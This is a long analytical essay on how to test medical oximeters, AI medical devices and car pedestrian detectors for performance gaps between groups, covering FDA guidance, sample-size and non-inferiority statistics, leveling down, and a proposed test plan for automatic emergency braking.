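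The center's news page, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), lists final guidance on dental curing lights and dental fillings in September, but none on oximeters through November 25. The 2013 guidance took more than five and a half years to go from draft to final. At that pace, the new guidance would be final in August 2030.

### A binding rule for infant monitors

One type of oximeter already has a binding requirement on skin tone. In November 2023, the FDA authorized the Dream Sock, an over-the-counter monitor worn on a baby's foot. Because it was the first of its kind, the agency set special controls, which are rules that every later device of the same type must also follow. The agency published the classification in the Federal Register on October 8, 2026.

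The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *Dream Sock*, requires companies to evaluate how skin pigmentation affects performance. The rule doesn't specify how many people to test or how large a difference is acceptable. The draft guidance is detailed, but companies don't have to follow it.

Owlet, the maker of the Dream Sock, measured the device's accuracy against blood samples in 18 healthy adults who wore it on a hand, because lowering a baby's oxygen on purpose would be unethical. The result was one pooled ARMS of 2.51 percent without motion. Owlet also examined skin tone in 70 children across the full Fitzpatrick scale and found no sign that darker skin reduced signal quality. But an oximeter can receive a clear signal and still calculate the wrong oxygen level from it.

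The low-oxygen alarm sounds when the reading falls below 80 percent. In a study of 66 babies in intensive care, its specificity was 99.86 percent, so it almost never sounded when oxygen was above 80 percent. Specificity doesn't measure how often an alarm fails to sound when it should. The threshold is in the range where the draft guidance would allow a difference of up to 3.5 points between skin tones. If a baby's true saturation were 78 percent and the monitor read 3 points high, it would show 81 percent and the alarm wouldn't sound.

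### Standards outside the United States

Many countries rely on an international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, and both versions of the FDA's guidance use its laboratory method. According to Martin and colleagues, the standard requires measurements from only ten people and has no requirements on skin tone. Its only measure of accuracy is ARMS. The International Organization for Standardization is now revising it, and Lipnick and colleagues report that the proposed new standard would define light, medium and dark skin by ITA.

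Outside the United States, that revision may matter more than the FDA's guidance. In the UK, the medicines and devices regulator doesn't approve devices directly. It expects manufacturers to follow the ISO standard, but compliance isn't mandatory.

In 2024, an independent panel led by Margaret Whitehead, which the British government had commissioned to review equity in medical devices, called for action on oximeters and other devices that may work less well for some groups. Two years later, Martin and colleagues described a system in which a company could still sell an oximeter in the UK without testing it on anyone with dark skin.

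### New oximeters with claims about skin tone

Manufacturers have begun to advertise performance across skin tones before the FDA has settled how to test it. A new Philips finger clip had a root-mean-square error (ARMS) of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, July 2026). Medtronic says its FDA-cleared Nell-EQ processor is "designed to support more consistent and reliable" readings across skin tones. In October, Masimo (2026) announced clearance of another new oximeter technology, smartSET.

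An ARMS of 1.6 percent is much better than the limit of 3, and less scatter helps every patient. But if that figure is pooled across all volunteers, readings could still differ by skin tone. Suppose a quarter of the volunteers had dark skin and the scatter was 1.4 points. The oximeter could then read about 1.5 points higher on them than on everyone else, the most the draft would allow when saturation is above 85 percent. Medtronic describes a design goal but doesn't say how large the remaining difference is.

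FDA clearance means that the agency found a device substantially equivalent to an older one, which does not settle these claims. While the draft is not final, a company can obtain clearance without meeting the new limits on differences in error between skin tones. A hospital comparing these products could ask each manufacturer for the average error in each Monk group, separately for saturations above and below 85 percent.

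## How large must a subgroup test be, and what should count as passing?

A tester needs about 2,200 people in each group to tell a miss rate of 5 percent from one of 7 percent. Almost none of the tests described so far had that many. Small tests often find no significant difference even when a real one exists, so a manufacturer should have to show that any difference is small. It should also have to show that each group is well protected, because it can close a gap by making the system worse for the better-protected group.

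### How many people a comparison needs

In a small test, luck can create a gap or hide one. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when the true rates are equal, which is the significance level. They also choose the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and often set it at 80 percent. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people this takes. If the groups are equal in size and their true miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs

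$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True miss rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 24% and 44% | 84 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

The top row is close to the rates that Li and colleagues found for adults and children, so 591 children were plenty for their main result. Halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the number needed, so testing a better detector requires a larger sample.

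Extra adults can't make up for a shortage of children. To distinguish a 5 percent miss rate among adults from a 7 percent miss rate among children, a tester with unlimited adults would still need about 1,280 children. For an oximeter, only patients whose oxygen is actually low count toward the miss rate. If 16 percent of blood samples are low, as in Martin and colleagues' study, a tester has to draw nearly 14,000 samples from each skin tone group to get 2,200 low ones.

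A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of missing none of $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. So zero misses among 100 children shows only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. Zero misses among the 41 or so children in Brandão's audit would have shown only that it was probably below about 7 percent.

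Some groups are too small for any test result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity that a test could confirm for each group size. For example, a system that misses half of all people would miss everyone in a four-person group one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, by chance. That is above the 5 percent threshold, so even missing all four people would not be a significant result.

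### Wilson's own calculation

Wilson and colleagues worked out how far to trust their own audit of skin tone. They used a cautious formula that allows for the worst possible scatter in the scores. For one model, it puts the margin of error at

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{n}}$$

With 100 darker-skinned people, the margin is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is about half that for the 387 lighter-skinned people. The two margins add up to about 0.25, more than twice the average AP75 gap of 0.112 that the researchers reported.

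The researchers estimated that confirming a gap of 0.05 would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many people who appeared large enough in the image to label. Seeing the gap across many models and training settings gave them some confidence, but testing more models doesn't increase the number of people in the sample.

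### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever a test finds no significant difference, so a manufacturer could improve its chances of getting one by testing fewer people. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of adults and 15 percent of children. It would almost never get the certificate if the test included 500 people in each group, but it would get one about 60 percent of the time with 50 in each.

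Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become statistically significant, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues noted of their posture data. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a study of insurance prices, Huang and Hooker (2026) address both problems with a kind of test that drug regulators already used to check that two medicines work alike. An equivalence test assumes the gap is too large unless the data show that it lies within a stated margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test checks only that the group in question isn't worse off by more than the margin.

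*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an auditor who presumes a system complies has to prove a violation, whereas if the auditor presumes it doesn't, the company has to prove compliance. It makes sense to put the burden on the company before a safety device goes on sale, because the company can collect the data and decide how many people to test.

### A worked example

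Suppose a carmaker has to show that its detector misses children at most 5 percentage points more often than adults. The tester calculates the gap and a 90 percent confidence interval around it:

$$(p_c - p_a) \pm 1.645 \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c} + \frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}}$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_a$ are the measured miss rates for children and adults, and $n_c$ and $n_a$ are the numbers tested. A 90 percent interval leaves a 5 percent risk of error at each end. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. In this example, the detector passes if the whole interval is below 5 points, fails if it is all above 5 points, and otherwise receives a verdict of insufficient information.

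| Tested in each group | Adults missed | Children missed | Interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 11 | −6.1 to 8.1 | No | Insufficient information |
| 400 | 40 | 44 | −2.6 to 4.6 | No | Pass |
| 400 | 40 | 88 | 7.8 to 16.2 | Yes | Fail |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Pass |

The measured gap is 1 point in both of the top two rows, but only the larger test can rule out a gap of more than 5 points. In the last row, the gap is real but small enough to accept.

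If a detector truly misses 10 percent of both groups, a test needs about 450 people in each group to give it an 80 percent chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 2,800 with a 2-point margin. If the detector misses 11 percent of children and still misses 10 percent of the other group, the same chance of passing with the 2-point margin requires about 11,600 people in each. A manufacturer can therefore save on testing by making the miss rates more equal.

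Statistics can't determine the margin, because it depends on how much harm a given gap does. Singh and colleagues suggest using the disparity in current practice as a guide. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for oximeters sets margins of 1.5 and 3.5 points and similarly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

A researcher can also report the tightest margin the data support and let readers judge whether it is tight enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models, does this. Li and colleagues' revised average miss rates by skin tone, which differ by less than half a point, can be read the same way. If these averages came from one detector, the upper end of the interval for the gap would be 2.6 points. For that set of images, this is more useful than "not significant" because it limits how much worse the average detector could be for darker-skinned people. For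 the four pedestrian detectors alone, the upper end is about 5 points, so a moderate gap remains possible. For the four general detectors, it is below zero.

### A floor, a gap limit, or both?

A detector can have a small gap between groups and still protect all of them poorly. Instead of limiting the gap, a regulator could set a floor, a minimum level of protection for every group. The next table compares some invented detectors against a floor (a miss rate of at most 15 percent in each group) and a gap limit of 5 percentage points. For simplicity, it ignores uncertainty in the rates.

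| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Floor | Gap limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad for everyone | 40% | 40% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Before an upgrade | 12% | 16% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| After the upgrade | 4% | 10% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Before adults' protection is cut | 4% | 12% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| After adults' protection is cut | 12% | 12% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

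If the only requirement is a limit on the gap between groups, a detector that misses 40 percent of people in every group passes, and so would drowsiness detectors that perform close to guessing. The upgrade fails, even though it protects both groups better, cutting the miss rate for children from 16 to 10 percent.

Requiring both is less safe than it looks, because the only detector that passes is the one whose maker tripled the number of adults it misses without reducing the number of children it misses. The maker could do this by raising the confidence threshold for tall bounding boxes.

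Adding a baseline for each group would prevent this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with such a baseline, so that no group is worse off than it would have been without a fairness requirement. The maker would then have to meet the gap limit by cutting children's misses from 12 to 9 percent.

The examples favor setting a minimum standard for every group and requiring that no group be worse off than under the previous version. A large gap between groups should prompt an investigation, since it suggests that better protection is technically possible, but it shouldn't automatically keep an improved system off the road. Any limit on the gap also has to suit the error rates. A detector that misses 0.5 percent of adults and 4 percent of children meets a 5-point limit, even though it misses children eight times as often.

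Testing a group against a floor also requires fewer people than comparing two groups, because the uncertainty comes from only one group. If a group's true miss rate is 10 percent, testing about 280 people gives an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate is below 15 percent.

### The argument over leveling down

Philosophers use the term "leveling down" for removing an inequality by making the better-off worse off. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, gives the example of blinding sighted people only to make everyone equal, not to help the blind. Almost everyone agrees that this would be wrong. Parfit's objection is that people who think inequality is bad in itself must still accept that it would be an improvement in one respect, and many people find even that absurd.

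Parfit thought the objection had great force but wasn't decisive. He described two positions that avoid it. The first, the Priority View, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, however well others are doing. A child's injury then matters because of how badly off the child is, regardless of the miss rate for adults. The second holds that inequality is objectionable only when it involves wrongdoing. Children could then have a claim to be raised to the level of adults, but not to have adults brought down to theirs.

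Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the view that inequality is bad in itself. He argues that the levelling down objection assumes what he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. In his counterexample, sinners come to fare better than saints, while the saints fare as well as before. Nobody is worse off, but many people would still think the situation was in some way worse. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, but he wouldn't blind anyone, because he thinks other things matter besides equality.

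According to *Prioritarianism* (2014), a survey article, Tom Christiano answers the leveling-down objection by arguing that caring about equality in some good already implies that more of the good is better than less, so a leveled-down outcome isn't better even from an egalitarian standpoint. Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown argue that the objection also applies to the Priority View.

None of these positions recommends that a safety device miss more adults when no child benefits. They disagree about an upgrade that protects everyone better but widens the gap. Someone who holds the Priority View has no reason to regret the wider gap. The egalitarians whom Parfit calls moderates would regret it but accept the upgrade, because nobody is worse off. Strong egalitarians might reject the upgrade.

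Leveling down also happens in practice. In a settlement over discrimination in its ads, Meta agreed to reduce differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the company's new system reduced those differences but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's compliance measures did not prevent this. *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down* (Huq, 2022) describes a similar choice in the courts. When a law treats two groups unequally, a judge can extend the better treatment to both or take it away from both.

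*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) favors a floor partly because a company can never improve its result by making the system worse for someone. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that protection can still decline under a floor. A maker whose detector misses 4 percent of adults could let that rise to 15 percent and still pass. A regulator also has to decide what the floor applies to, since a detector could meet a floor on misses by triggering the brakes for almost everything.

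*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) adds that when resources are fixed, some leveling down may be unavoidable. In a car, the limited resource might be drivers' tolerance of false alarms. If lowering the threshold for child-sized boxes causes more false alarms, engineers may have to raise it for other boxes. Adults would then lose some protection so that children could gain some, which is easier to defend than a loss that helps nobody.

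### Which groups to test

Testers should choose the groups before they see any results. Otherwise they can always find one that the system treats badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) notes that any imperfect system could be accused of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Testers have good reason to include a group if there is earlier evidence of a gap, or if its members give the system a weaker or less familiar signal, as children and wheelchair users may for a camera and people with dark skin do for an oximeter.

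Testing one trait at a time can hide differences between groups defined by a combination of traits. Suppose a system misses 5 percent of lighter-skinned men and of darker-skinned women, but 15 percent of lighter-skinned women and of darker-skinned men. If the four groups are equal in size, the miss rate is 10 percent for men, for women, for lighter-skinned people and for darker-skinned people, so testing by sex or skin tone alone shows no gap.

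But combining traits quickly increases the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no traits, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. With 680 people in each, the test would need about 1.8 million people. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of programs that predict patients' medical risks, divided patients into 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

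*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proposes multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the population, so that small groups with unreliable results count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. For example, in Li and colleagues' data, children's miss rate was 19.6 points above the overall rate, but children made up only 2.9 percent of the people, so the weighted disparity is less than 0.6 points. With as many children as adults in the images, the same detectors would have a weighted disparity of 5 points, so a company judged by this measure would have a reason to leave children out of its test images.

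Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose two scores that use the same standard for every group. The "optimist's" score is the highest level of performance that the data can't rule out for any group, and the "pessimist's" is the highest level that the data confirm for every group. If a detector finds 27 of 30 wheelchair users and does better for everyone else, the optimist's score is 99 percent and the pessimist's is 81 percent. Testing more wheelchair users would probably raise the pessimist's score and lower the optimist's, so only the pessimist's score gives a company a reason to test more of them.

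The optimist's score usually rose with more data in the experiments too, but the researchers also trained the models on that data, which probably improved them. A company that only enlarged its test would not get that benefit.

No one can test every combination properly. Testers can start with those that have a plausible physical reason for poorer recognition, such as children at night, and publish the number of people and the interval for the rest. They can then report that the information on a group of 30 is insufficient, instead of only including the group in the average.

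### Many comparisons at once

If a tester compares 20 groups at the 5 percent level and the system treats them all equally, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64 percent, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 20. Distinguishing a 10 percent failure rate from a 15 percent one then takes about 1,300 people in each group instead of 680. Searching many groups first and then retesting only the group with the worst result on new people often requires fewer people.

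When a system must pass a non-inferiority test in every group, adding groups does not raise the 5 percent chance that a system unacceptable for one group will pass that group's test. But it does make a good system more likely to fail at least one. With an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, a good system has only about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80 percent, the maker in the earlier example would need about 1,100 people in each group instead of 450.

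### Repeated images of one person

The formulas so far assume that each observation is of a different person. If a tester films 100 children for 30 frames each, the result is 3,000 images but not 3,000 independent trials, because misses in successive frames tend to go together. With $m$ images of each of $n$ people and a correlation of $\rho$ between results for the same person, the images are worth about

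$$\frac{n \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 190.

This matters for some of the studies described earlier. Khoshkdahan and colleagues analyzed labeled boxes around pedestrians in 34,720 images from three cameras on the same car, so one person may appear more than once. The 3,000 pairs of readings in the FDA's draft could come from as few as 150 volunteers, and anything unusual about one person's finger may affect all of that person's readings.

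The clustered bootstrap avoids having to guess the correlation. The tester draws people at random from the test, putting each one back after the draw, and includes all the images of anyone drawn. The tester then calculates the gap and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* used this method for its margins, resampling pairs of test items instead of people.

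### Wrong labels

Labeling mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. If 10 percent of the people labeled as lighter-skinned actually have darker skin, and 20 percent of those labeled as darker-skinned have lighter skin, the measured gap is

$$\text{true gap} \times (1 - 0.10 - 0.20)$$

Labeling errors would make a true gap of 7 points appear as 4.9, assuming that mislabeled people are as easy to detect as others in their true group. In an ordinary significance test, the tester would then need about twice as many people to find the gap. In a non-inferiority test, the errors help the manufacturer, because careless labeling makes the two groups look more alike. A regulator that sets a margin therefore also needs a standard for the labels.

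Even with an instrument, measured skin tone depends on where the tester measures it. Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, measured the index fingers of four volunteers. One volunteer's finger had an individual typology angle (ITA) of 14 degrees on the palm side and minus 53 on the back, which are "fair" and "very dark" on the researchers' scale. When they used a phone camera instead, the same skin measured lighter at a higher exposure setting. Street photographs also vary in exposure, which the annotator can't control.

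Leaving out people who are hard to label is also a problem. Of the 4,979 people in Wilson and colleagues' training images who appeared large enough to label, 1,466 (29 percent) received no agreed label of lighter or darker skin. If many of them were in shadow or turned away, the audit excluded some of the people detectors are most likely to miss.

Age labels can also exaggerate a gap. If annotators judge age partly by size, they will label some short adults as children and some tall teenagers as adults. The group labeled as children will then contain more small figures than it should, and detectors miss small figures more often. Recording volunteers' real ages would avoid this. For existing photographs, a tester can have several people relabel a sample and calculate how much the gap changes when the doubtful cases move between groups.

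## What would the oximeter record require of AI medical devices and vehicles?

No general US rule limits how much less reliably an AI medical device or a car may protect one group than another. The FDA recommends that companies analyze an AI device's results by subgroup, but few publish such results. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a child dummy in only one test, which is run in daylight. The failures of oximeter testing are a good reason to test AI medical devices and cars more strictly, although some remedies that suit medical devices, such as labels, do little for pedestrians.

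### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

On the day it released its oximeter draft in January 2025, the FDA also published a draft for medical devices that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that companies plan a subgroup analysis before they test a device. The subgroups should generally be based on sex, age, race, ethnicity, the hospital that supplied the data and the brand of equipment. The list does not include skin tone, but the draft also recommends adding other factors that may affect performance.

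The draft is vague about how many people companies should test. A company that claims a certain level of performance in a subgroup should test enough people to support the claim statistically. A company that makes no such claim needs only "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup." This is the wrong incentive for a safety device, because a company can run a smaller test by making no claims about subgroups.

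In other ways, the FDA asks more of AI device makers than it asked of oximeter makers in 2013. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the agency says three or more sites in different parts of the country may be appropriate. A company without demographic data should explain why it has none and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

None of this is binding, and it won't be after the FDA finalizes the draft. The draft was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Taylor reported that finalizing it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it could be final by the end of September 2027.

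### Few devices come with results by group

Several teams have counted how often companies report on subgroups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2023, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers those from 2024. For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's website for clinical studies of 903 devices and found them for 505. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed published studies of radiology software.

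| Review | What it covers | What was reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 devices | Participants' demographic characteristics | 4.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices | Participants' sex | 43.5% |
| | | Participants' race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 devices with a clinical study | Information on sex subgroups | 28.7% |
| | | Information on age subgroups | 23.2% |
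| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies | Performance by sex, age or race, with patient numbers | 14.1% |

Most of these figures overstate what a hospital can learn, because a summary may show that 40 percent of the patients were women without giving the device's accuracy for women. Only Walston and colleagues clearly counted how many products had results reported by group. They found such results for 52 of 252 products, and only eight studies gave both results and patient numbers by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report results by group.

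The same researchers calculated how much an overall figure can hide. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a device finds. If the overall sensitivity is $S$ and a group makes up a share $x$ of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

Studies of the chest X-ray program Lunit Insight CXR reported an average sensitivity of 84 percent, and about 47 percent of the patients were women. If the disease was equally common in both sexes, the program could have found as few as 66 percent of the cases in women while missing none in men. By the same calculation, sensitivity could be as low as zero for a group that made up 14 percent of the patients, the share of Asian patients in a typical dataset. These figures are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the program performs.

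Few AI medical devices have prospective trials, which enroll patients in advance instead of reusing old records. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Of those trials, 27 percent reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported race or ethnicity.

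It is often unclear whether an AI medical device is intended for children. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that 4.4 percent of AI devices are labeled for children and that nearly 60 percent of intended-use statements give no patient age. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* reports that only one in five devices approved for children had used children's data in its algorithm.

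*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found the same problem in Japan, with no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products it covered. Three products had results by scanner brand. One of them found 65 percent of lung nodules in scans from GE machines and 69 percent in scans from Canon machines.

When results are missing, hospitals can't check whether a device works badly for some patients, just as they couldn't with oximeters. The missing results don't show that it does.

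### Which pedestrians the braking rules cover

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, has five kinds of pedestrian test. In each, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian dummy.

| Dummy's position | Dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 10–60 | Day and night |
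| Crossing from the left, faster | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Emerging from behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 | Day |
| Standing in the lane | Adult | 10–55 | Day and night |
| Walking along the lane | Adult | 10–65 | Day and night |

This standard is better than the 2013 oximeter test because it is binding and because a carmaker can't offset a collision with the child dummy by doing well with the adult one.

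The gaps in coverage are large, though. No test puts a child on a dark road, and none takes place in rain or fog. The procedures vary speed, position and light but not clothing, which made a large difference in IIHS and ADAC tests. The Code of Federal Regulations defines only two pedestrian dummies, an adult and a child, by their appearance and how they reflect radar, and neither represents a wheelchair user.

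The standard was due to apply to most new cars made from September 2029. In November 2026 the Transportation Department announced a two-year extension, which would move the date to September 2031.

Rules elsewhere could also allow some groups to be protected less well than others. Euro NCAP, whose ratings are not law, also uses adult and child dummies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but doesn't distinguish between groups of road users in that standard. The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle approval law, so its requirements for representative data don't apply to them directly.

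### What the oximeter failures call for before release

In 2013, the FDA accepted oximeter tests with only two dark-skinned volunteers. AI device makers usually test more people than oximeter makers did, but often not enough to judge performance in a small group. The median sample size was 300 among the devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* for which one was reported. A group that made up a tenth of such a sample would have 30 people. Even if the device missed none of them, that would show only that its miss rate for the group is probably below 10 percent.

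In a test of sensitivity, the number of people with the disease matters more than the total number tested. Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating the sensitivity of a program that detects tuberculosis to within about 5 percentage points for each sex requires at least 139 infected men and 139 infected women. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, that takes about 2,800 patients. The study they used as an example had 1,232. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they checked, 14 may have been too small. A company should therefore have to plan for enough cases in each group, whether or not it makes a claim about that group.

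The test groups should also be based on whatever affects the signal. A company that tests a camera-based skin cancer program by race alone would repeat the problem with the hospital studies of oximeters, which used race as a stand-in for skin tone.

Oximeter makers reported a single error figure pooled across skin tones, so hospitals could not compare devices by skin tone. For AI devices, the FDA suggests an optional "model card," a short standard description of a device and its performance. The agency could require the card to include a table of results by group, with the number of people and the confidence interval for each.

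Regulators need to require a pass mark as well as published results. Under the 2013 guidance, an oximeter could read almost 5 points too high on dark skin and still pass. The FDA can't set one pass mark for every AI device, because missing a stroke is worse than missing a cavity, but it could require each company to propose a minimum sensitivity for every group in advance and justify it medically. A large gap between groups should prompt an investigation even if every group meets the minimum, for the reasons given in the previous section.

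A minimum standard is especially important because 97.1 percent of the devices that Windecker and colleagues counted went through the 510(k) process, which can carry a gap between groups over from an older device to a new one. More than a third of the older devices that companies cited in 2024 didn't use AI, according to Almarie and colleagues. A new device should have to match the older one in every group and also meet a minimum that doesn't depend on the older device.

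Oximeter makers tested healthy people, often with warmed hands, while hospitals used the devices on patients with poor circulation. Testing an AI device only on clear scans from one teaching hospital would be an equivalent mistake. The Japanese nodule program shows that the brand of scanner can affect how well a program works. If poorer hospitals own older scanners, a program that does worse on those scanners will also do worse for poorer patients, and a test at a well-equipped hospital won't reveal the problem.

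### What they call for after release

The FDA's oximeter draft sets no deadline for retesting older devices. AI software is easier to retest than an oximeter, because a company can run an old program on a new set of labeled scans without recruiting anyone. Regulators could reasonably set a deadline of a year or two for retesting it, starting with the most widely used products.

The FDA acknowledges in its AI draft that disclosing a significant risk to a subgroup on a label may not be enough to control it. A label helps only when the reader can act on it, for example by choosing another device or ordering a second test. Otherwise the company should fix the device or exclude the group from its intended use. Exclusion protects those patients from errors but also denies them the device's benefits.

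Reports of problems with oximeters could not reveal the gap, but the Michigan physicians found it in 2020 in hospital records, some of them from 2014 and 2015. If regulators had required someone to compare oximeter readings with blood samples every year, the gap could have been found about five years earlier.

The FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring an AI device's performance after a 510(k) clearance. It may require one for the first device of a new type or as a condition of formal approval, but few AI devices take those routes. A useful plan would count how many people in each group the device examined and check its negative results, since a missed tumor isn't reported until someone notices it. A hospital could have radiologists reread a random sample of the scans in which the program found nothing.

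### A test plan for a pedestrian detector

The following plan applies these requirements to a car with AEB. The pass marks and numbers are illustrative.

At 50 km/h, the car needs about 14 meters to brake to a stop. A person therefore counts as missed if the car's software hasn't detected them by the time the car is 20 meters away, even if it detects them later. The extra 6 meters give the car a little under half a second to confirm the detection and apply the brakes.

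The tester recruits 300 people for each of five groups.

| Group | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
| Adults under 65 with lighter skin | Comparison group |
| Adults under 65 with darker skin | Photo audits found no consistent gap but included few people at night |
| Children aged 4 to 10 | All eight detectors in the largest audit missed children more often |
| Adults aged 75 and over | The main audits combined them with younger adults |
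| Wheelchair users | No audit has published a miss rate |

Volunteers or their parents report the volunteer's age and any disability, and an instrument measures skin tone on the face. The tester films each person three times: by day, partly hidden by a parked car; at night in dark clothes; and at night with reflective strips on the arms and legs. For safety, the volunteers stand still while the car approaches at 10 km/h with a driver ready to brake. The tester keeps only every fifth frame, so the car appears to approach at 50 km/h.

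A detector passes if it misses at most 8 of the 300 people in each group under each condition. A detector with a true miss rate of 5 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 2 percent would pass about 85 percent of the time.

But the detector has to pass 15 times, once for each combination of group and condition. If the results were independent, a detector with a 2 percent miss rate would have only a 9 percent chance of passing them all, while one with a 1 percent miss rate would have a 95 percent chance. The carmaker therefore needs a detector with a miss rate considerably below the limit for every group.

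A separate 5-point limit on the gap would add nothing here. Even if the detector missed 8 children and no adults, the gap would be 2.7 points, and the upper end of its 90 percent confidence interval would be about 4.2 points. That gap would still be unlikely to occur by chance, so a gap of 2 points or more should require the carmaker to look for a cause.

The plan also needs a limit on false alarms. The federal standard has two tests for needless braking, one over a steel plate and one between two parked cars. Ordinary driving is a better test. If a car drives 30,000 kilometers without braking needlessly, it probably brakes needlessly less than once per 10,000 kilometers on average.

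Next, the tester checks the finished car on a track, at full speed, with moving adult, child and wheelchair dummies. The tester does 60 runs with each dummy under each of the three conditions, or 540 in total. If the car never hits the dummy in a set of 60, its collision rate for that dummy and condition is probably below 5 percent. These runs test the radar, tracking and brakes as well as the camera, but they can't replace the volunteers, because 60 runs with one dummy show how the car responds to only one body.

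When the carmaker updates the software, an independent laboratory replays the recordings through the old and new versions. It rejects the update if the new version performs clearly worse for any group, unless the carmaker can justify the decline. The laboratory needs new recordings whenever the carmaker switches to a new camera. It should keep the recordings secret and replace some each year so that engineers can't tune the detector to the people in them.

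After release, the carmaker samples road recordings to track how far away its cars first detect people in each age group. If that distance falls for children, the laboratory investigates before the change could show up in crash records.

### Where the comparison fails

The history of oximeters shows how tests can fail to reveal that a device works less well for some groups, but it doesn't show which groups a camera will detect less reliably. Testing pedestrian detectors by skin tone is sensible, but the evidence gives more reason to worry about children.

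The FDA examines a company's evidence before a medical oximeter goes on sale. US carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA doesn't approve them in advance, though it can test them later and order recalls. No federal reviewer can therefore ask for missing subgroup results before a car goes on sale, so any requirement for those results has to be in the standard itself, where it would bind every carmaker. Adding the child dummy to the existing night tests would be a simple start. Ratings programs could act sooner because they can change their tests without changing the law.

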